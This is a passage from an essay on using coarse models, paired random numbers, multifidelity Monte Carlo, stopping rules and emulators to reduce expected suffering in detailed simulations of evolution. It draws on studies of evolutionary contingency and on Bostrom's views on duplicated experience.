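*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, earlier system for disease models. The system keeps a separate random stream for each kind of decision. A newborn's place in those streams depends on its parent's random numbers, so an extra birth elsewhere doesn't change it. When two individuals meet, the program combines a random number from each, so the result doesn't depend on who else is around. The same method would suit fights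 or matings between simulated animals.

Klein and colleagues compared this system with ordinary shared seeds by simulating populations with and without health programmes. One programme prevented severe bleeding after childbirth. When it reached 10% of mothers, the system needed 38 times fewer simulations than shared seeds to estimate the effect on maternal deaths equally precisely. When it reached 90% of mothers, the system needed only about 3 times fewer, because the two runs then differed in many more lives. This suggests the system may save few simulations when modelling evolution, where the coarse program treats every animal differently from the detailed one.

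### Which events count as the same

Labelling events means deciding which events in two runs are the same, and Buffalo and colleagues stress that nobody can automate this choice. In their example, a patient has an appointment at a clinic, but a different health worker is on duty in each run. The patient gets the same random number in both runs if the modeller ties it to the appointment, but different numbers if the modeller ties it to the particular patient and worker. Either choice can be sensible. Other events have no counterpart, such as the births of children to someone whose life a vaccine saved in only one of the runs.

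Asteroids, eruptions and changes in climate are easy to pair because they come from outside the organisms, so they can have the same date and place in both programs. Mutations are harder to pair. Two programs that represent the same genes could share mutations, but a program that only tracks average body size has no genes to mutate. Individual deaths are harder still, because a coarse program that multiplies a population by 0.97 contains no individual deaths, and in the detailed program no single random number decides whether an animal lives. Once a species exists in only one of the two runs, nothing that happens to it can be paired with an event in the other.

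So the civilization can give paired runs the same large-scale random events, but often not the same small-scale ones. How much this matters depends on whether small differences stay small.

### How paired histories drift apart

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose two histories differ by one part in a million and the gap doubles every 1,000 generations. After 20 doublings, or 20,000 generations, the gap is as large as the quantity being measured. Making the initial match a thousand times closer delays this by only ten doublings, or 10,000 generations, and both periods are short compared with 500 million years.

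Klein and colleagues found that giving paired runs the same random draws helped less over longer periods. They simulated HIV and compared continuing a circumcision programme with stopping it. To estimate the infections averted over 5 years, their system for sharing draws needed 24 times fewer simulations than ordinary shared seeds. The advantage fell to 2.3 times over 20 years and 1.4 times over 50 years (about two human generations), because the programme's indirect effects eventually reached most people in the simulation.

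Multilevel Monte Carlo has the same problem. Fang and Giles (2018), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo Method for Ergodic SDEs without Contractivity*, study equations for quantities that change under random shocks. In some systems, two paths that receive the same shocks move towards each other, so old errors fade. In chaotic systems the paths separate, and the variance of the correction can grow exponentially with the length of the simulation. If it grows too fast, the multilevel method loses its advantage over running only the fine simulation.

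Their remedy is to connect the two paths with a "spring", an extra term in the equations that pulls each path towards the other. The spring slightly distorts the dynamics of both paths, so the method reweights each result by how likely its path would have been without it. With the spring, the variance of the correction grows only in proportion to the simulated time. Apart from logarithmic factors, halving the error takes about 4 times as much computation, compared with 8 times for ordinary Monte Carlo. *Higher-order spring-coupled multilevel Monte Carlo method for invariant measures* (2024) combines the spring with a more accurate way of stepping through time.

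A spring probably couldn't hold two evolutionary histories together for long. It can only pull together quantities that both programs represent. Both may have population sizes, but a survival table has nothing that corresponds to the state of a nervous system. The reweighting also requires the program to calculate how a nudge changes the odds of everything that follows, which is much easier for a simple random shock than for an animal's behaviour.

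Oliver, Simmons and Moser (2021), in *Extensions to Multifidelity Monte Carlo Methods for Simulations of Chaotic Systems*, use statistics such as long-run averages as outcomes because these are more predictable than a chaotic system's state at a given moment. For example, nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next July, but July's average temperature is fairly stable and depends on things like latitude. Any such average still comes from a limited stretch of simulated time, so it includes some sampling error. These errors are unrelated in the fine and coarse models, so they add variance to both sets of results without adding covariance, which lowers the correlation.

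The simplest case of their formula shows by how much. Suppose the two programs would agree perfectly if it weren't for this unshared luck. Let β (beta) be the standard deviation due to unshared luck divided by the standard deviation due to everything the two runs share, and let it be the same in both programs. If the shared variance is S, each program has a total variance of S(1 + β²), while the covariance is just S. So

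ρ = 1 / (1 + β²)

In the running example, a correlation of 0.95 means that 95 of the 100 units of variance come from shared causes and 5 from unshared luck. This makes β about 0.23.

Oliver and colleagues tested their method on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a simple chaotic system, with ten uncertain inputs. They ran 1,000 trials, each with as much computing time as 64 runs of the finest model. The standard deviation of the estimates was about a quarter of what fine runs alone gave, and fine runs alone would have needed about 16 times as much computation to match it.

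Pairing worked here because the outcome depended on inputs that all the models shared. In evolution, those inputs would be a planet's conditions, such as its gravity, climate and amount of land. If histories differ mainly because their planets differ, the scores in a pair can stay correlated long after the events have stopped matching. If every history takes place on a copy of the same planet, the pairs lose this source of correlation.

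Oliver and colleagues also estimate the correlation without running the finest model. They run the next-finest model and use an estimate of its error to work out how well it would agree with the finest. Their 192 trial inputs took about as much computing time as 15 fine runs. This would appeal to a civilization that doesn't want to run detailed histories just to measure ρ. But the method assumes that the two finest models solve the same equations at different resolutions, which isn't true of a survival table and a simulated nervous system. It might work for two simulations of nervous systems, one with less detail in each neuron, though then both might be sentient.

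### How repeatable evolution is

Biologists have argued for decades about how much small events matter in evolution. Gould, who proposed replaying the tape of life, doubted in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that anything like humans would reappear. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he held that life can take many routes to a few destinations, so a replay would change only minor details. The main evidence for this view is convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) cites the rotating motor that drives a microbe's tail, which evolved independently in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

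*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews experiments that Gould thought nobody could do. Identical populations of microbes that evolve separately under the same conditions usually end up with similar fitness, but their traits are less alike, and their genetic changes even less so. Outcomes also repeat more often among close relatives than among lineages with long separate histories. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but woodpeckers use their beaks and the aye-aye uses its fingers. A coarse program might well predict that something will evolve to eat the grubs without predicting what it will look like.

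The best-known exception to repeatability comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. They feed on glucose, but the liquid they live in also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. A 2008 paper by Zachary Blount and others, quoted in Discover's *Historical contingency & evolution in E. coli*, reports that more than 30,000 generations passed before any population evolved the ability to use citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. Blount, Lenski and Losos note that after 65,000 generations only one population had done so.

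Lenski's laboratory keeps frozen samples of each population, so Blount's team could restart the successful one from different points in its past. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) quotes the results. No mutants that could use citrate appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often. The team concluded that by generation 20,000 some earlier mutation had made the ability to use citrate easier to evolve.

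Biologists disagree somewhat about what this shows. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, say it is unclear why citrate use took so long to evolve and why it evolved in only one population. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, write that the absence of further cases gives the impression of an accident of history, and other biologists have cited their own work as evidence against that reading. Twelve populations in one environment can't show how rare the ability would be elsewhere.

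A coarse model of the experiment that left out the earlier mutation couldn't predict which population would evolve citrate use, even if it got the average exactly right by giving each population a 1 in 12 chance. Its results would have no correlation with the real ones.

The fate of an established lineage can be just as hard to predict. In the population that evolved the ability to use citrate, bacteria with and without the ability coexisted for more than 10,000 generations. The lineage without it then died out (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015, *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*).

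#### Replays with digital organisms

Researchers can replay digital evolution far more often. In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) evolved 200 populations of up to 3,600 self-copying programs in Avida. The task rewarded programs for learning which signal meant "left" and which meant "right". After about 3,600 generations, only 16 populations had evolved to learn. Most of the others made mistakes and corrected them instead.

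Ferguson and Ofria then picked four lineages that had evolved learning and restarted evolution about 50 times from every 50th step along each one. In one lineage, the chance of evolving learning stayed around 8% for most of the first 400 steps. It was 20% at step 400, 44% at 450 and 84% at 500, and the lineage began to learn at step 537. Finer replays of all four lineages showed that large jumps in this chance occurred at single steps, often single mutations. These mutations were not obviously important when they occurred.

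In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) found a similarly sudden jump in the chance of success for programs evolving to classify numbers as small or large. Only 3 of 1,000 populations solved the problem. They replayed each successful population 100 times from every generation. In one population, the chance of success rose from 1% to 40% in a single generation, while the best program's score didn't change. A coarse model that tracked only the best score would not have shown this jump.

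Suppose half of all histories pass such a turning point, after which a trait evolves 84% of the time, while in the other half it evolves 8% of the time. Suppose also that the coarse program always gets the turning point right, but that luck after that point is independent in the two programs. If both programs report only whether the trait evolved, their correlation is 0.58, and the civilization still needs 66% of the detailed runs. If the coarse program instead reports the probability, 84% or 8%, rather than drawing a random number to decide whether the trait evolved, the correlation rises to 0.76 and the share of detailed runs falls to 42%. This takes no extra computation, but most of the remaining luck is in the detailed runs, where the coarse program can't remove it.

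These experiments probably overstate how common sudden jumps are, because the researchers chose to replay rare successes. Ferguson and Lalejini add that nobody knows whether lessons from one population or system carry over to others. Still, replays like these probably hurt no one, so a civilization could use them to roughly estimate which outcomes depend on small accidents before it runs any detailed history.

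### Choosing questions that stay correlated

With unlimited coarse runs and the best λ, the share of detailed runs still needed is 1 − ρ². The table also gives the β that would produce each correlation in the simple case above.

| Correlation ρ | Unshared luck relative to shared causes (β) | Detailed runs still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 19% |
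| 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 96% |

When unshared luck matters as much as everything the runs share, three quarters of the detailed runs are still needed. The multilevel method needs more because it sets λ = 1. If the two programs' scores have the same spread, the variance of the difference within a pair is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of a single score, so when the correlation ρ is below 0.5, correcting the coarse average with these differences is less precise than using the detailed runs alone.

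The civilization also can't be sure which row it is in. If ten pairs with normally distributed scores show a correlation of 0.95, a 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the civilization may need as many as 36% of the detailed runs or as few as 2%. *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling* (2026) finds that designs based on a few trial runs can look more precise than they are. This problem is worse for the more flexible methods when the coarse models have no clear order of quality. A small sample may also contain none of the rare histories in which the two programs diverge badly.

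Pairing is more promising for averages over many lineages than for single lineages, because luck that affects one lineage at a time tends to cancel out. Suppose an outcome has a correlation of 0.2 for a single lineage, so β² = 4. In an average over 100 lineages whose unshared luck is independent, β² falls to 0.04 and the correlation rises to 0.96. The civilization then needs 8% of the detailed runs instead of 96%. But lineages in the same history eat and infect one another, so their luck may not be independent. If a new disease appears in only one of the two runs and spreads to every lineage, averaging won't remove its effect.

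Pairing is also promising over short periods, since the paired histories have less time to diverge. Paired runs are better suited to estimating how fast a new predator spreads over the next thousand generations than to predicting which animals will be alive in a hundred million years. Pairing is likely to work better for broad outcomes, such as how well a population is adapted to its surroundings, than for particular traits or genes.

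By these standards, the cooperation score in the running example is a poor choice. It measures the most intelligent species in each history, a single lineage whose rise may depend on a long chain of accidents. A correlation of 0.95 therefore looks optimistic unless differences between planets account for most of the variation. The average cooperativeness of all social species would probably correlate better. But a civilization that wants to know whom it might meet in space needs to know about the most intelligent species, and the average could be a poor guide to them.

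## Choosing the number of runs when the cost is suffering

If coarse and detailed results have a correlation of 0.95 and coarse runs are unlimited, about 10 detailed histories can replace 100. But coarse runs are harmless only if nothing in them can feel, and nobody can be certain of that. Even a small risk of suffering in each run adds up over thousands of runs. Engineers whose coarse runs take computing time look for the mix of detailed and coarse runs that reaches a given precision in the least time. The civilization can use the same mathematics with expected suffering in place of computing time.

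### How much suffering a run contains

The expected suffering in one run is the product of four quantities:

expected suffering = probability of sentience × number of lives × time spent suffering per life × intensity

Nobody knows how to compare intensity across species, and the probability of sentience is very uncertain, but the best plan depends only on the suffering ratio w, which is the expected suffering in one coarse run divided by the expected suffering in one detailed run. Anything that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose both runs contain the same number of animals, which would suffer equally long and equally badly if they were sentient. Then w is the ratio of the two probabilities of sentience. If those are 0.5% for the coarse run and 50% for the detailed run, for example, w is 0.01.

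The time spent suffering is hard to define. Mogensen notes in *Welfare and felt duration* that a minute can feel much longer or shorter than a minute, and that small animals with fast metabolisms, or digital minds, might experience time very differently from us. A computer that simulates 500 million years in three weeks runs its animals about nine billion times faster than real ones. Organism-seconds measure time inside the simulation, so the speed doesn't affect them. If time on an outside clock mattered instead, a coarse run that took an hour rather than three weeks would contain about 500 times less suffering for that reason alone. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as open questions whether objective or experienced duration matters, and whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. If they could, the product would need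 a fifth quantity.

### The plan with the least suffering

Let one detailed run contain one unit of expected suffering. Then n detailed runs and m coarse runs contain n + wm units. Let N be the number of detailed runs the civilization would need without any coarse ones, which is 100 in the running example. To match their precision, the two-level estimator has to satisfy

(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/m = 1/N

Many combinations of n and m do this. To find the best one, the civilization can compare what one more run of each kind achieves. Another detailed run lowers the left side by about (1 − ρ²)/n². Another coarse run lowers it by about ρ²/m², but adds only w units of suffering, so it achieves ρ²/(wm²) per unit. If one of these is larger than the other, the civilization can reduce suffering by shifting runs towards that kind. At the best combination they are equal, which gives

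m/n = ρ / √(w(1 − ρ²))

Substituting this into the precision requirement gives the total suffering as a share of what N detailed runs alone would contain:

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√w)²

Giles uses the same kind of argument to find how many runs each level should have, and Peherstorfer and colleagues give the same ratio for computing time. The algebra works for any quantity that adds up from run to run.

These are the results for the running example.

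| Suffering ratio w | Detailed runs | Coarse runs | Suffering compared with 100 detailed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | unlimited | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10.0 | 3,057 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 12.7 | 387 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 24.6 | 150 | 62% |
| 0.52 | 31 | 131 | about 100% |

A ratio of 0.0001 makes almost no difference. At 0.01 the saving is still large, but the civilization replaces most of the coarse runs with a few additional detailed runs. At 0.25 the coarse runs contain more suffering in total than the detailed runs. At about 0.52 the saving disappears, and above that ratio the civilization should use only detailed runs.

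Setting the ratio of total suffering to 1 gives the break-even point for any correlation:

w = (1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / (1 + √(1 − ρ²))

A coarse program that predicts the detailed one poorly is worth using only if it is much less likely to cause suffering. Its chance of causing suffering must be below 0.25 times the detailed program's when the correlation between their results is 0.8, and below 0.07 times when the correlation is 0.5.

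A program of intermediate detail can help even if it might cause some suffering. Suppose a survival table has a correlation of 0.8 with the detailed program and a w of 0.0001, while a program of individual animals that obey simple rules has a correlation of 0.95 and a w of 0.1. With only the table to help the detailed program, total suffering is 37% of the original amount. With only the rule-following animals it is 38%. For two coarse programs, the formula from Peherstorfer and colleagues becomes

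(√(1 − ρ₁²) + √(w₁(ρ₁² − ρ₂²)) + ρ₂√w₂)²

where the rule-following animals are program 1 and the table is program 2. This comes to 23%. The table averages out the luck that it can reproduce, so the civilization needs fewer runs of the program that might hurt someone.

### When tiny chances add up

A low probability of sentience doesn't guarantee a low w, because w also depends on how many lives each program contains. Coarse animals take so little computation that a coarse program might track every animal on the planet, while the detailed program simulates one in a million and fills in the rest with statistics. Suppose a coarse animal has only a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, compared with one in two for a detailed animal. Then

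w = 1,000,000 × (0.000001 / 0.5) = 2

A coarse run then contains twice as much expected suffering as a detailed run. If the civilization had assumed a w of 0.0001 and chosen 10 detailed runs and 3,057 coarse ones, the total would be 10 + 2 × 3,057 = 6,124 units. That is about 61 times the total for 100 detailed runs and no coarse ones.

The civilization could avoid this by tracking populations instead of individuals, so that nothing in the program corresponds to a single animal. There are also reasons to think that a table feels nothing. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About* concludes that a robot that chooses every response from a giant lookup table is probably not conscious, even if it cries when insulted, because consciousness depends on working through the right steps and not just on reaching the same answer. A survival table leaves out even more of those steps. But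 the essay doesn't draw a sharp line, and allows that something as simple as a thermostat might matter to an extremely small degree. If so, a large enough number of them could matter a lot in total.

An expected value also doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread. The coarse animals all run on the same program, so probably either nearly all of them can feel or none can. In the example with w = 2, the coarse runs very probably hurt nobody, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that they hurt an enormous number of animals. A civilization that minimizes expected suffering treats this gamble the same as a guaranteed harm of the same average size. One that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would want fewer coarse runs, and one that ignores very small probabilities would want more.

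### Less suffering can take more computing

Suppose a coarse run takes 1% of the computing time of a detailed run and has a w of one in a million. In the running example, the plan with the least computing uses 13 detailed runs and 361 coarse ones, and takes as much computing time as 16.6 detailed runs. The plan with the least suffering uses 10 detailed runs and 3,610 coarse ones, and takes as much computing time as 46.1 detailed runs. By choosing the second plan, the civilization would nearly triple its computing to reduce suffering by 23%. A compromise of 11 detailed runs and 795 coarse ones achieves two thirds of that reduction with only 14% more computing than the first plan.

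The conflict is greater when the coarse program might be sentient. If the coarse runs still take 1% of the computing time but w is 0.25, the engineers' 13 detailed runs and 361 coarse ones contain 13 + 0.25 × 361 ≈ 103 units of suffering. That is slightly more suffering than in 100 detailed runs alone, although it takes only a sixth of the computing time.

The two aims can also favour different coarse programs. Suppose the alternative to the program with w = 0.25 is a table that takes the same computing time and causes almost no suffering, but has a correlation of only 0.9. Engineers would prefer the program, which needs 17% of the original computing time, compared with 28% for the table. A civilization concerned about suffering would prefer the table, which can cut suffering to 19% of the original amount, compared with 62% for the program.

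Even the best of these plans leaves an enormous amount of suffering. A 90% reduction from 100 histories still leaves about 10³⁹ organism-seconds, the equivalent of 5 billion years of animal life on Earth. The civilization might also respond to the reduction by asking for more precise answers. Lowering the standard error from 1 to about 0.32 takes ten times as many runs, which would cancel the reduction.

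### Counting the pilot runs

The best plan depends on ρ, so the civilization first needs to estimate it from a small pilot set of trial pairs. *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling* notes that people with limited budgets can often run only 5 to 20 pairs. If ten pairs show a correlation of 0.95, the true value could still be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99. If coarse runs are harmless, the share of detailed runs needed could then range from 36% down to 2%.

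With w = 0.01, the best plan has 13 detailed runs if the correlation is 0.95, but the true correlation might be as low as 0.80, which requires 41, or as high as 0.99, which requires only 4. If it is 0.80, 13 detailed runs and 361 coarse ones give a standard error of about 1.7 instead of 1. If it is 0.99, the pilot alone contains more detailed runs than the civilization needed.

Engineers often don't count the pilot runs in the budget. *Automated Model Tuning for Multifidelity Uncertainty Propagation in Trajectory Simulation* (2025) calls this the offline approach. It makes sense if someone can reuse the same estimate of ρ for years, but the animals in the pilot suffer just as much. Ten discarded pairs would raise the number of detailed runs in the example from 13 to 23. Dai and colleagues instead reused the pilot pairs in the final estimate. They kept the number of later runs the same, but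 a civilization that didn't need the extra precision could run ten fewer detailed histories.

*Automated Model Tuning* also describes an online approach. The program estimates the correlations from a few pairs, works out the best plan, runs the extra pairs it requires and updates the estimate, repeating until a new plan requires no more. This prevents an unnecessarily large pilot, but one bad early estimate can still lead to too many detailed runs. Suppose the first five pairs suggest a correlation of 0.9 when the true value is 0.95. With w = 0.01, the plan requires 23 detailed runs instead of 13. If the civilization ran all the missing pairs at once, it would simulate ten histories unnecessarily, so it would do better to add one or two at a time. It could also stop too soon if the early correlation is high by chance, because five pairs with an observed correlation of 0.95 are compatible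 with a true value as low as 0.42.

*Optimally balancing exploration and exploitation to automate multi-fidelity statistical estimation* (Dixon, Gorodetsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that seems well suited to the civilization's problem. It runs the detailed program only in an exploratory phase, together with all the coarse ones, and uses the results to fit a formula that predicts the detailed score from the coarse scores. Every detailed run therefore contributes to the answer. The method spends the rest of the budget on coarse runs to estimate their average scores, which it puts into the formula. After each new set of exploratory runs, it estimates whether further exploration would reduce the final error more than spending the same budget on coarse runs would.

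Dixon and colleagues tested this on a simulation of a material bending under a load, with four coarser versions that took between 1/64 and 1/4,096 of its computing time. The error was close to that of an ideal method that knew all the correlations in advance and spent no computing time estimating them. The amount of exploration varied from trial to trial, but the error changed little, so the method doesn't need to find exactly the right number of exploratory runs. For the civilization, each program's expected suffering would replace its computing time. The supporting theory assumes that a straight-line formula links the programs' results, which may not be true for simulations of evolution.

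Whatever the method, errors in ρ are the main reason a plan falls short of the best one. *Sample correlation adjustments* attributes about 74% of the variation in this shortfall to errors in the correlation, and the rest to errors in the two standard deviations. It proposes planning with an adjusted correlation instead of the observed one. For each possible adjustment, the method calculates the worst expected loss over all the true correlations that the pilot makes plausible, then chooses the adjustment with the smallest worst-case loss. In tests that included a NASA simulation of a spacecraft landing, the adjustment gave more precise estimates when pilots were small. The civilization could apply the same idea to suffering, weighing the unnecessary histories it would run if ρ were higher than expected against the imprecise answer it would get if ρ were lower.

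### Stopping early

The civilization may also be able to stop before finishing its planned runs. Researchers who test treatments on animals have studied how to do this. In a group sequential design, they divide an experiment into stages, analyse the results after each one, and stop if the answer is already clear or the experiment has become unlikely to find an effect.

Neumann, Grittner and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing efficiency of preclinical research by group sequential designs*, simulated experiments that compared two groups of 18 mice, with analyses after 12, 24 and 36 animals. Each extra analysis adds to the risk of a false alarm, so the early tests have to be strict. With one standard set of thresholds, the experiment stops after 12 animals only if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 0.06% of the time. The threshold rises to 1.51%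 after 24 animals and 4.71% after 36, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at about 5%.

When the treatment had a large effect, equal to one standard deviation, the sequential designs used an average of 27 to 31 animals instead of 36, depending on the stopping rule. Neumann and colleagues put the reduction at about 20%. The rule that used the fewest animals detected 75% of real effects, compared with 83% for the ordinary design. With 72 animals and the option of stopping unpromising experiments early, two of the three rules used nearly 30% fewer animals. When the effect was half as large and there were only 36 animals, the sequential designs used one or two fewer animals, because the early results were rarely clear enough to stop.

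Neumann and colleagues searched open-access biomedical articles from 2010 to 2014 and found only one study that explicitly used a sequential design to test a treatment in rats or mice. In a more recent study, *Effects of therapeutic hypothermia on brain function in a refractory cardiac arrest*, the researchers set their stopping rules before collecting any data, and stopped at six animals per group after an interim analysis found no significant differences. This spared the remaining animals, but with so few per group, they could have missed a real effect.

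The civilization's sample would be about as small as an animal experiment's. Most stopping rules come from clinical trials with many patients, and *Group sequential designs for in vivo studies* points out that animal experiments usually don't meet the rules' assumptions. It adapts the rules for two common tests. *Challenging current scientific practice* recommends dividing an experiment into a series of mini-experiments, each with new animals, and combining the results as they come in. The original purpose of mini-experiments was to vary the conditions deliberately, so that a result is less likely to depend on one laboratory's set-up. The civilization could likewise run its detailed histories in small batches on different kinds of planet. *Challenging current scientific practice* also suggests that someone other than the experimenter should do the interim analyses, so that early results don't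 influence how the experimenter carries out the rest of the experiment.

In a laboratory, the main drawback of working in stages is delay, since researchers have to analyse each stage before they start the next. This may not matter to the civilization. If one detailed history takes up its whole computer for three weeks, it has to run the histories one after another anyway, and can check the results after each one.

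A more serious problem is that stopping early can exaggerate the result. In the simulated experiments with 36 mice and a true effect of 1, the median estimate among significant results was 1.09 with the ordinary design and between 1.14 and 1.27 with the sequential ones. Experiments tend to stop early when luck has made the effect look larger than it is. The exaggeration matters to a civilization that wants to know the average cooperation score, not just whether it exceeds a threshold.

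The civilization could stop when the estimate is precise enough, such as when its estimated standard error falls below 1, instead of when it looks striking. With normally distributed scores this doesn't bias the average, because a sample's spread is unrelated to whether its mean is too high or too low. The estimated error may still be too small by luck, so the civilization should set a minimum number of runs. The rule is riskier if a few rare histories have extreme scores, because a sample that misses them looks precise and the civilization would stop with a wrong average.

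### Keeping detailed runs for later questions

The civilization can reuse its detailed histories. If it records how aggressive, long-lived and intelligent each species became, as well as how cooperative, it can use the same ten histories to correct coarse estimates of all four traits. When it writes a better coarse program, it can run that program with the starting conditions and random events of the old histories and compare the results with the detailed scores it already has. This creates ten new pairs without any new detailed runs.

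Reusing the ten histories has limits. If they are unusually peaceful, every answer that relies on them may be wrong in the same direction. And if the civilization adjusts its coarse program to match them, it can no longer use them to test how well the program would do on other histories.

The civilization also has to decide what to record before it knows what it will want to ask. For example, a record of a history with 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds would fill 10⁴¹ bits even at one bit per neuron per second. Keeping only the starting conditions and the seed for the random numbers would take far less space, and the computer could recreate the whole history exactly from them. If the civilization also saved a snapshot every million years, it could revisit any moment by rerunning at most a 500th of the history. But rerunning part of a history means simulating its animals again, and they may suffer again.

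### Whether a replay adds suffering

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. An exact replay of a history adds as much suffering as the original contained if Duplication is true, but none if Unification is true.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly by pointing to what Unification would imply. Copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm. If the universe is infinite, as it may be, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could cause any pain that didn't exist anyway. Experience would also depend on distant events in a strange way. Your brain might stop producing experiences at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a sequence of states that another brain went through millions of years ago.

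Bostrom also argues that counting identical experiences only once would undermine our reason for trusting measurements. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure any given quantity wrongly, but we can trust our measurements because observers who get the right result greatly outnumber those who don't. Under that way of counting, there would be one experience of each possible result, and the right one would no longer be more common.

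The philosopher Arnold Zuboff gives the only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found. He imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical sensations. A surgeon swaps a small part of one for the matching part of the other, and repeats this until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of those brains, you would end up at the other end of the table, though there would be no point at which you moved there. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whoever they belong to.

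In a 2008 reply on a mailing list, a contributor named Bruno called the ethical argument wishful thinking. That is fair, because a view can have unwelcome consequences and still be true. Bruno also suggested that ethics would still matter even if every experience occurs, because some histories are more common than others. But if it matters how common a painful history is, replaying it might make things worse after all.

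Bostrom's argument from evidence is harder to dismiss in this way, and Duplication seems the safer assumption. If the civilization gives Duplication a probability of 80%, a replay still contains 80% as much expected suffering as a new history. A new history would usually be the better choice, because it can include the missing measurement and also adds to the sample. Replays make more sense when the civilization wants to understand one particular history, such as the only one in which a cooperative species appeared, and needs just a short part of it. If it changes an event to see what would have happened instead, the animals after that point are in new states, so their suffering counts on either view.

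Unlike a replay, reading a stored record does not run the animals' mental processes again. The essay on Reducing Suffering holds that having a static description of a computation is not the same as performing it. On that view, the civilization can analyse its records as often as it likes without adding suffering.

Duplication also affects how the civilization should protect its simulations against hardware faults. A simple precaution is to run the same history on two computers and compare the results, but this would double the suffering. Bostrom describes a circuit that avoids this problem by giving each basic component a twin and merging their outputs before the next step. In Bostrom's view this creates no second experience, because a single component does far too little to support one. As the twins run for longer stretches before merging, parts of the experience begin to exist twice. The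 civilization could therefore check for errors after every small operation instead of comparing whole histories.

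## Emulators and parameter calibration

Ten detailed histories might be enough to estimate one average, such as mean cooperation across a mixture of planets. But the civilization may also want to know how cooperation depends on a planet's temperature, gravity and land area. Ten values of each make a thousand combinations, and running ten detailed histories for each combination would require 10,000 histories. An emulator could replace most of these. It is a statistical model, fitted to the results of some simulations, that predicts the results of others and gives an error range for each prediction.

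### How a Gaussian process predicts

Many emulators are Gaussian processes, which assume that similar settings give similar results. The user starts with a best guess for the result at every setting, called the prior mean, and a standard deviation for how far off that guess might be. A formula called the kernel gives the correlation between the results at any two settings. This correlation is close to 1 for neighbouring settings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them increases.

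If the results at any set of settings jointly follow a normal distribution, these ingredients determine the best prediction for a setting that nobody has run:

prediction = prior mean + sum over all runs of weight × (result of that run − prior mean)

The kernel determines the weights, and runs at similar settings usually count most. If the simulation is deterministic, the prediction at a setting that has already been run equals that run's result, with no uncertainty. At settings far from every run, the weights fall to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior mean with the full prior uncertainty.

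### Scaling the coarse result and correcting it

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined a few runs of a complex program with many runs of simpler versions. Their example used two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. The method assumes that at every setting

detailed result = scale factor × coarse result + correction

and treats the correction as a Gaussian process. *Multi-fidelity surrogates for mechanics of composites* (2026) explains that the scale factor captures the overall linear relationship between the two programs, while the correction captures local bias that scaling can't explain. The method works best when the correction varies more smoothly than the results themselves, because a few detailed runs are then enough to learn it.

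Suppose the planets differ only in average temperature. The civilization has coarse scores for cooperation at every temperature but detailed scores at only three, and the scale factor is 0.8.

| Temperature | Coarse score | 0.8 × coarse score | Detailed score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 30 | 24 | 30 | +6 |
| 14°C | 50 | 40 | 42 | +2 |
| 18°C | 60 | 48 | 46 | −2 |

To predict the detailed score at 12°C, where the coarse score is 45, the civilization needs the correction there. Suppose the correction has a prior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, and that the correlation between the corrections at two temperatures d degrees apart is exp(−d²/32). That is 0.61 for temperatures 4 degrees apart and 0.14 for temperatures 8 degrees apart. The formula then gives

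correction at 12°C = 2 + 0.49 × (6 − 2) + 0.68 × (2 − 2) − 0.15 × (−2 − 2) ≈ 4.6

The predicted detailed score is 0.8 × 45 + 4.6 = 40.6, with a 95% range from 39.3 to 41.9. A straight line between the detailed scores at 10°C and 14°C would have given 36. The emulator's prediction is higher because the coarse scores rise steeply just above 10°C.

The example takes the scale factor, the kernel and the prior mean as given. In practice the civilization would have to estimate them from the same runs, and three detailed runs are far too few. The example also treats each score as exact, although histories on identical planets differ by luck. If scores at a given temperature have a standard deviation of 10 in both programs and a correlation of 0.95 within pairs, the correction from a single pair varies by about 3.5 points by luck alone. A Gaussian process can allow for this by adding random error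 to each result, but this widens the error ranges.

#### How well it has worked

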